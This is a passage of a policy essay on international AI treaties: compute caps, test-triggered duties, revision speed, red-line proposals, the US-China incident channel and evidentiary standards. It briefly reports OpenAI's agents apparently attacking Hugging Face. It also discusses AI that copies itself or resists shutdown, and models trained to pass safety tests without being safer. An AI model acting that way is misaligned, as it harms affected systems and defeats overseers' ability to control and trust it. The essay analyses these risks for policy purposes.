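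The idea comes from the ozone treaties, in which governments first committed to research and set limits later. Finke reverses part of that order because AI develops much faster. The cap would apply from the start, and the parties would postpone only the decision about when to relax it.

The default is a weakness in this plan because an extension also needs agreement. A government that wanted to end the cap could reject both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that if unanimity seems too unlikely, it might be enough for a chosen group of signatories to agree. Drafters could also copy the 1987 rule for CFCs, so that the cap would continue unless a large majority voted to end it. That would protect the cap better, but some governments might then refuse to sign.

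Finke would also allow a state to withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is mainly concerned that a state outside the treaty could acquire enough chips to train a model at the limit and start building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every state capable of developing frontier AI had joined.

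The plan covers raising the cap but has no procedure for lowering it. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, which is at the low end of the estimates, a cap left unchanged for five years would then permit a capability that originally needed 243 times as much compute. The new organisation would therefore also need the power to propose reductions.

### When a test result triggers a duty

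Governments could avoid choosing a date by making a conditional commitment, in which a state agrees now to do something specific if a stated test gives a stated result. For example, a state might promise to stop the release of any AI model that can copy itself to other computers without human help.

Governments that disagree about the future can sign such a promise without first settling who is right. Suppose the duty would cost 50, and Norland thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will reach the threshold, while Sudland thinks the chance is 80%. Norland expects an unconditional duty to cost it 50 and a conditional one to cost only 5. Norland will probably pay nothing if its own estimate is right, but the duty will probably take effect if Sudland's is.

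Finke thinks restrictions based directly on capability may be possible, and says they would not need relaxation conditions if they captured the danger accurately. But nobody has yet specified a level of capability in a way that withstands deliberate manipulation. Governments would also disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict.

The measurement problem therefore returns, because the start of the duty depends on a test. If the trigger were a 24-hour time horizon, whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached it would again depend on how cheating was counted. A developer would also have a reason to test its model badly, since a low score avoids the duty. Under a relaxation condition, the developer would instead want a high score on a safety test, so it might train the model to pass that test without making it safer in other ways.

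Drafters could reduce these problems by having an independent body run the tests. They could also make the duty begin on a fixed date unless the developer shows that its model lacks the ability. The fixed date removes the incentive to test badly, but it puts the burden of any uncertainty on the developer.

### Revisions that take years and tests that last months

The parties revised the Montreal Protocol eight times between 1990 and 2018, at first about every two and a half years, then after gaps of about eight and nine years. Nine years also passed between the first two sulphur protocols. The longest measured AI time horizon grew from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in about a third of that time.

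Tests can become outdated even sooner. Four months after METR introduced its enlarged set of tasks, the set could no longer reliably measure the best models, so a treaty that named those tasks would already have needed revision.

The table shows how much time horizons would grow during several legal procedures if the horizons kept doubling every four months. One procedure is that of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, whose members can change its lists of protected species at their regular meetings. Governments submit proposals 150 days before the meeting, and changes take effect 90 days after it, though a member can opt out of a change.

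| Procedure | Time | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| CITES, from proposal to legal force | 8 months | 4 times |
| Montreal adjustment, at its normal minimum | 12 months | 8 times |
| 1985 sulphur protocol, from signature to legal force | 26 months | about 90 times |
| Montreal's maximum interval between scientific reviews | 4 years | about 4,000 times |

The last figure is an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the growth will continue for four years. But even the quickest procedure in the table would take twice as long as METR's tasks lasted. The table's times also exclude any wait for the next meeting.

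Meeting more often would help only up to a point. Koremenos's model suggests that governments gain little from renegotiating before they have learned something. The top of the error range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 13 times the bottom, while a year of growth at the same pace would be only eightfold. A government comparing one model's score from each of two successive years might therefore not be sure how much had changed. Trends across many models would be more informative.

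A treaty can also contain a formula that changes the limit without a vote. Suppose a compute cap falls sixfold each year to offset more efficient training, and capability is measured by the compute it would originally have needed. If efficiency actually rises threefold a year, the cap will tighten too quickly and the permitted capability will halve each year. If efficiency rises 16-fold, the permitted capability will grow 2.7-fold a year, which is still wrong but much closer than the 16-fold growth under a fixed cap. In either case, the parties would need to correct only the rate, which they could do less often.

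Governments could also keep control of the aims and the most serious consequences, and let a technical body replace outdated tests within weeks. Governments might not trust such a body, since a change of test can decide whether a model is legal. One safeguard would be to run the old and new tests side by side for a time and publish both sets of results.

### Does easy revision invite weakening?

Governments that can easily change a limit can also easily weaken it. Koremenos notes that, in conventional international relations thinking, a state makes a commitment credible by restricting its own future choices. Finke warns that AI companies would use the months before an expiry date to prepare for a rapid expansion. Lobbyists would also know when to apply pressure.

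The ozone treaty is somewhat reassuring because its parties used adjustments mainly to tighten limits, though they also made exceptions. The ban on CFCs allows uses that the parties agree are essential, and in 2018 the parties let industrialised countries use small remaining amounts of HCFCs, a less harmful replacement for CFCs, for a few more purposes. These exceptions did not destroy the treaty, and they may have kept some governments from opposing the larger cuts.

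But the chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so tighter limits could increase their sales. AI developers would have much more to gain from a looser cap, especially if each year of restraint made the next generation of models more valuable. The Montreal Protocol's history is therefore weak evidence that an AI treaty's limits would also be tightened.

A rigid limit can also fail, because a government that cannot change a number it considers wrong may refuse to join, ignore the limit or leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002 when it no longer wanted the restrictions.

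Drafters can also make a limit harder to loosen than to tighten. For instance, they could let a simple majority of the parties lower a compute cap, but require a three-quarters majority, an independent assessment and a delay of several months to raise it. However, a state would know before joining that others could tighten the limit against its wishes, and that it would struggle to loosen a limit that proved unnecessary. It might then insist on a shorter notice period for withdrawal, which would reduce the protection the voting rule gives the cap.

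## What do governments and researchers want to bind now, and what do they want measured first?

By early December 2026, no state had accepted a binding international limit on the capabilities of AI models or on the compute that companies use to train them. Governments disagree about whether to negotiate one, but only part of that disagreement is about measurement. Better measurement could produce an agreement if governments would sign once AI tests were perfectly accurate, but a government that would still refuse objects to something other than measurement.

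### Red lines by the end of 2026

The best-known appeal for binding limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. The signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

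They argue mainly that some harm from AI could be irreversible. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed, writes that "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". The organisers add that waiting will leave less room to intervene, and that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding cross-border disasters.

The organisers do not endorse any particular red line, and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. They give examples, some about how people use AI and others about what AI systems can do. The table lists five of them, with what an inspector would need to find out for each.

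| Example of a prohibition | What an inspector would have to establish | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI take critical decisions about nuclear weapons | Who or what can give the order | Which decisions are "critical" |
| Manipulating large populations with AI that persuades better than human experts | How persuasive the system is compared with experts | Which experts, and how large a population |
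| Releasing AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can fix them | The speed of attack and the speed of repair | Whose defences, and over what period |
| AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without permission | Whether the system has the ability | How much improvement is "significant" |
| AI that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of it | Whether the shutdown works | How fast is "immediately", and whether every copy must stop |

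Inspectors would check the nuclear prohibition by examining a chain of command rather than a capability score, although armed forces would be reluctant to let them. Most of the others depend on a quantity that the drafters have yet to choose. Another example, a ban on deploying AI that "facilitates" the development of weapons of mass destruction, would be especially hard to apply. The laboratory trial with novices could not even establish whether AI raised or lowered their chance of success.

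The organisers' timetable is less ambitious than the appeal. They suggest that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing ministers could announce them. Either would start work on a treaty. The organisers also report that participants in every workshop raised the same six kinds of danger, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with making weapons. That suggests some agreement, at least among those who chose to attend, about which dangers matter, but not about where to set limits.

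People can distrust AI measurements and still want limits. Gary Marcus, who objects to time horizons based on a 50% success rate, signed the appeal. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* publicises a demand to go further and halt frontier AI altogether. Governments would still have to define which models count as frontier models, even though a halt seems to avoid the choice of a number.

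### What did 22 leaders ask for?

Twenty-two political leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September 2026. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of signatories.

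The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave the main argument for doing this internationally: "because these risks cross borders, effective safeguards will require international cooperation" (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

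The text is nonbinding and sets no numerical limit. It is closer to the intermediate approach, in which states first accept duties to measure and report. It mentions thresholds but does not specify the capabilities covered, the levels, or who would decide whether a model had crossed one. It also directs its request for mandatory testing to companies, although only governments can make testing mandatory.

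Under the proposal, crossing a threshold would only trigger a meeting, which makes imprecise measurement easier to accept. If evaluators wrongly conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, governments would hold an unnecessary meeting, not take countermeasures against an innocent state. They could therefore start with rough thresholds and improve them. The disadvantage is that governments could attend the meeting and do nothing.

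Some campaigners wanted more than the appeals that leaders made at the UN that week. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the leaders' text. In November he asked countries for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor will have to hold them to that deadline.

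### Shared terms and shared tests first

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, has argued that no single threshold can permanently separate safe AI systems from unsafe ones. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute cap permits increasingly capable models, which supports his point. A model's safety also depends on its safeguards and on who uses it, and neither compute totals nor capability scores measure these.

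However, this argument applies only to a permanent threshold, not a provisional one. Governments set speed limits and revise them, even though the speed at which driving becomes unsafe depends on the car, the road and the weather. The parties to the Montreal Protocol similarly began with a limit that turned out to be too weak, and later tightened it.

Other Chinese experts may not share Liu's view. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing, signed the *Global Call*. President Xi Jinping asked for shared governance rules and technical standards in a July speech in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His request is compatible with agreeing on definitions first, but it does not commit China to any particular order.

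The strongest reason to define terms first is that two governments can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, adds that definitions favour some countries over others. It urges India to influence what counts as an "incident" or a "capability threshold" before Washington and Beijing decide between themselves. India has long argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. Accurate tests would not remove that concern, because a limit on new models could preserve an existing lead even if applied perfectly.

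Some governments have begun to compare their tests. In November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Later exercises covered more languages, as well as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

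These exercises resemble the round robins in which European laboratories compared their methods for analysing acid rain. They can show when two institutes get different results from the same model, and help them find out why. But the acid rain programme included both Cold War blocs, and a treaty later required its members to pay for its centres. The AI network has no such treaty and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The *Global Call*'s organisers think the network could help verify red lines, but China would probably not accept the findings of a body it does not belong to.

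### Opposition to global rules as such

EconoTimes reports that President Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also said that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. In that account, he did not object that the danger could not be measured.

His administration had already taken this position in the G20, a group of major economies. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a September Reuters report that the US would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

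The best case for this position is that AI could bring large benefits that international rules might delay, and that the United States is ahead and wants to stay there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the second point in a television interview the day after the Shenzhen summit. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. A treaty that slowed American companies while others evaded it might make Americans less safe.

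Better verification would address the fear of evasion, but not the objection to outside control or the wish to stay ahead. The American position also obstructs those who want to measure first, because the 22 leaders would have a new international institution enable verification, and the United States opposes new institutions of that kind.

The next test is the G20 leaders' summit, which the United States will host on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) lists deregulation, energy and technological innovation as the host's priorities. Stan reports that Canada, which signed the September text, planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20's agreed language has no legal force, but governments cite it when they act at home, so a sentence rejecting new oversight bodies would help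 opponents of the leaders' proposal.

Such opposition can also stall a proposed rule that is not numerical, as talks on autonomous weapons show. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets without human control. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and any decision needed everyone's agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the countries settled for two more years of work on a possible accord. They did not commit to making it binding.

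Countries that want binding rules could adopt them without the others. The organisers of the *Global Call* mention the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which a coalition of smaller states and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. A similar treaty on frontier AI would accomplish less, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A coalition could refuse to let non-compliant models into its markets, as the ozone treaty's parties restricted trade in CFCs, but it could not inspect data centres in countries that stayed out.

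### What have the United States and China agreed?

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for AI, and the next meeting is due by November. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

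Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA he expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These two triggers would produce very different numbers of calls, since an agent can enter a computer without doing any damage. Triolo also said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

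The Tribune argues that the Cold War hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no shared definition of an AI incident. This matters less if calls are voluntary. The 1963 agreement that set up the hotline said only that it was for emergencies, and either government could decide when to use it. A duty to call needs a clearer trigger, because otherwise neither side can tell whether the other has complied. The trigger need not be a number. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

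One advantage of basing an agreement on incidents rather than capabilities is that investigators can count the computers an agent entered or the hours a hospital was closed. But it may take time to discover who was responsible. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack dates it to 11–13 July 2026, and the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a treaty required notice within 48 hours of an attack, the responsible state would have missed the deadline by then. The period would have to start at the discovery, which would give companies a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

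Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and the American government had not yet published its own account. EconoTimes adds that the Chinese account described no specific safety mechanism. Neither government appears to have published a threshold for using the incident channel.

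Bessent described one new understanding on 20 November, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would extend a 2024 statement in which the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But in the remarks that AsiaOne quotes, Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions and operations. Only the first wording clearly covers a drone choosing a single target.

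No published text settles which version the leaders meant, so the understanding is best treated as political until a text shows otherwise. It requires no capability score but would still be hard to verify. For example, an officer who approves every recommendation from an AI system within two seconds is involved in the decision, and a rival government could not easily tell that officer from one who sometimes refuses. A day after Bessent spoke, the Geneva talks ended without a commitment to binding rules on autonomous weapons.

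### How much evidence should a rule require?

Researchers who study AI policy disagree more about what governments should do before they have evidence than about whether evidence is valuable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures adopted early on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared and some harm may no longer be preventable. The report does not recommend a particular policy. Its 2025 edition described two approaches that governments and companies were trying. One triggers safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

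*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, warns that a very high standard of evidence can distort policy. Companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to disclose. Harms that have already happened are also easier to study than unprecedented ones, so a government that acts only on strong evidence will tend to neglect the latter. The paper cites tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

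The paper proposes regulating first in ways that produce evidence. It lists 15 goals for regulators, including model registration, independent assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Most would require developers to disclose or document something, without limiting what they may build.

The historical comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is persuasive about motives but less so about AI, because in both of those cases the danger turned out to be real. In the 1980s, alarms about dying European forests were often exaggerated, and demands for better evidence helped to correct them. That such demands have been used to cause delay does not show that any particular demand is unreasonable. The proposed disclosure rules avoid much of this difficulty because they would be useful even if the alarm about AI proved false.

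In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that three ways of estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are all too unreliable to guide policy. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and there is no close comparison. The second is to calculate the risk from theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes using physical laws, but nobody has an equivalent theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, but forecasters cannot build up a record of accuracy on an event that happens at most once.

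The size of the disagreement supports them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-term questions, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median answer was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

To see when that difference matters, suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000, a strict cap on AI would cost 100 and halve the risk, and a reporting duty would cost 2 and reduce the risk by a tenth.

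| Probability of catastrophe | Value of the cap (cost 100) | Value of the reporting duty (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 150 | 30 |
| 0.38% | 19 | 3.8 |

The cap is worthwhile if the experts' figure is right but not if the superforecasters' is, while the reporting duty is worthwhile in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies like the reporting duty, which make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But if, as they object, nobody can estimate the probability reliably, a government has no better reason to assume 0.01% than 10%. Their objection also applies mainly to unprecedented catastrophes, since testers can measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network.

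### Facts, and who should bear the doubt

Part of this dispute is about facts. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can forecast an unprecedented catastrophe better than chance, whether bad behaviour in tests predicts disasters outside them, and whether research will reduce the uncertainty before serious harm occurs. Evidence could change people's minds about these questions, although forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be checked in time to help. A narrower forecast, such as how many serious security breaches AI agents will cause next year, can be checked against incident reports if companies have to file them.

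Researchers also disagree about what should happen while the facts are unknown. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by Chinese and Western scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), places the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", and suggests rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Narayanan and Kapoor place the onus on governments instead. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government has to justify a restriction before imposing it.

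Suppose everyone accepts a test result showing that a new model multiplies a novice's chance of making a pathogen by somewhere between 0.8 and 3. Under the scientists' rule, the developer has not shown that the model is safe and may not release it. Under the Princeton researchers' rule, the result does not justify a ban, but the government could still tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA. A larger trial might narrow the range and end the disagreement about this model, but the two sides would still disagree about what to do with the next model whose results are unclear.

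A strict requirement to prove safety would block harmless models too. But if regulators have to prove danger and only the developer has the data, the developer can avoid restrictions by withholding it. Casper and colleagues' disclosure rules would reduce this second problem without settling who has the burden of proof. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat gathering evidence as a policy goal. The two groups are therefore closest on reporting duties and furthest apart on bans that would take effect before the evidence is clear.
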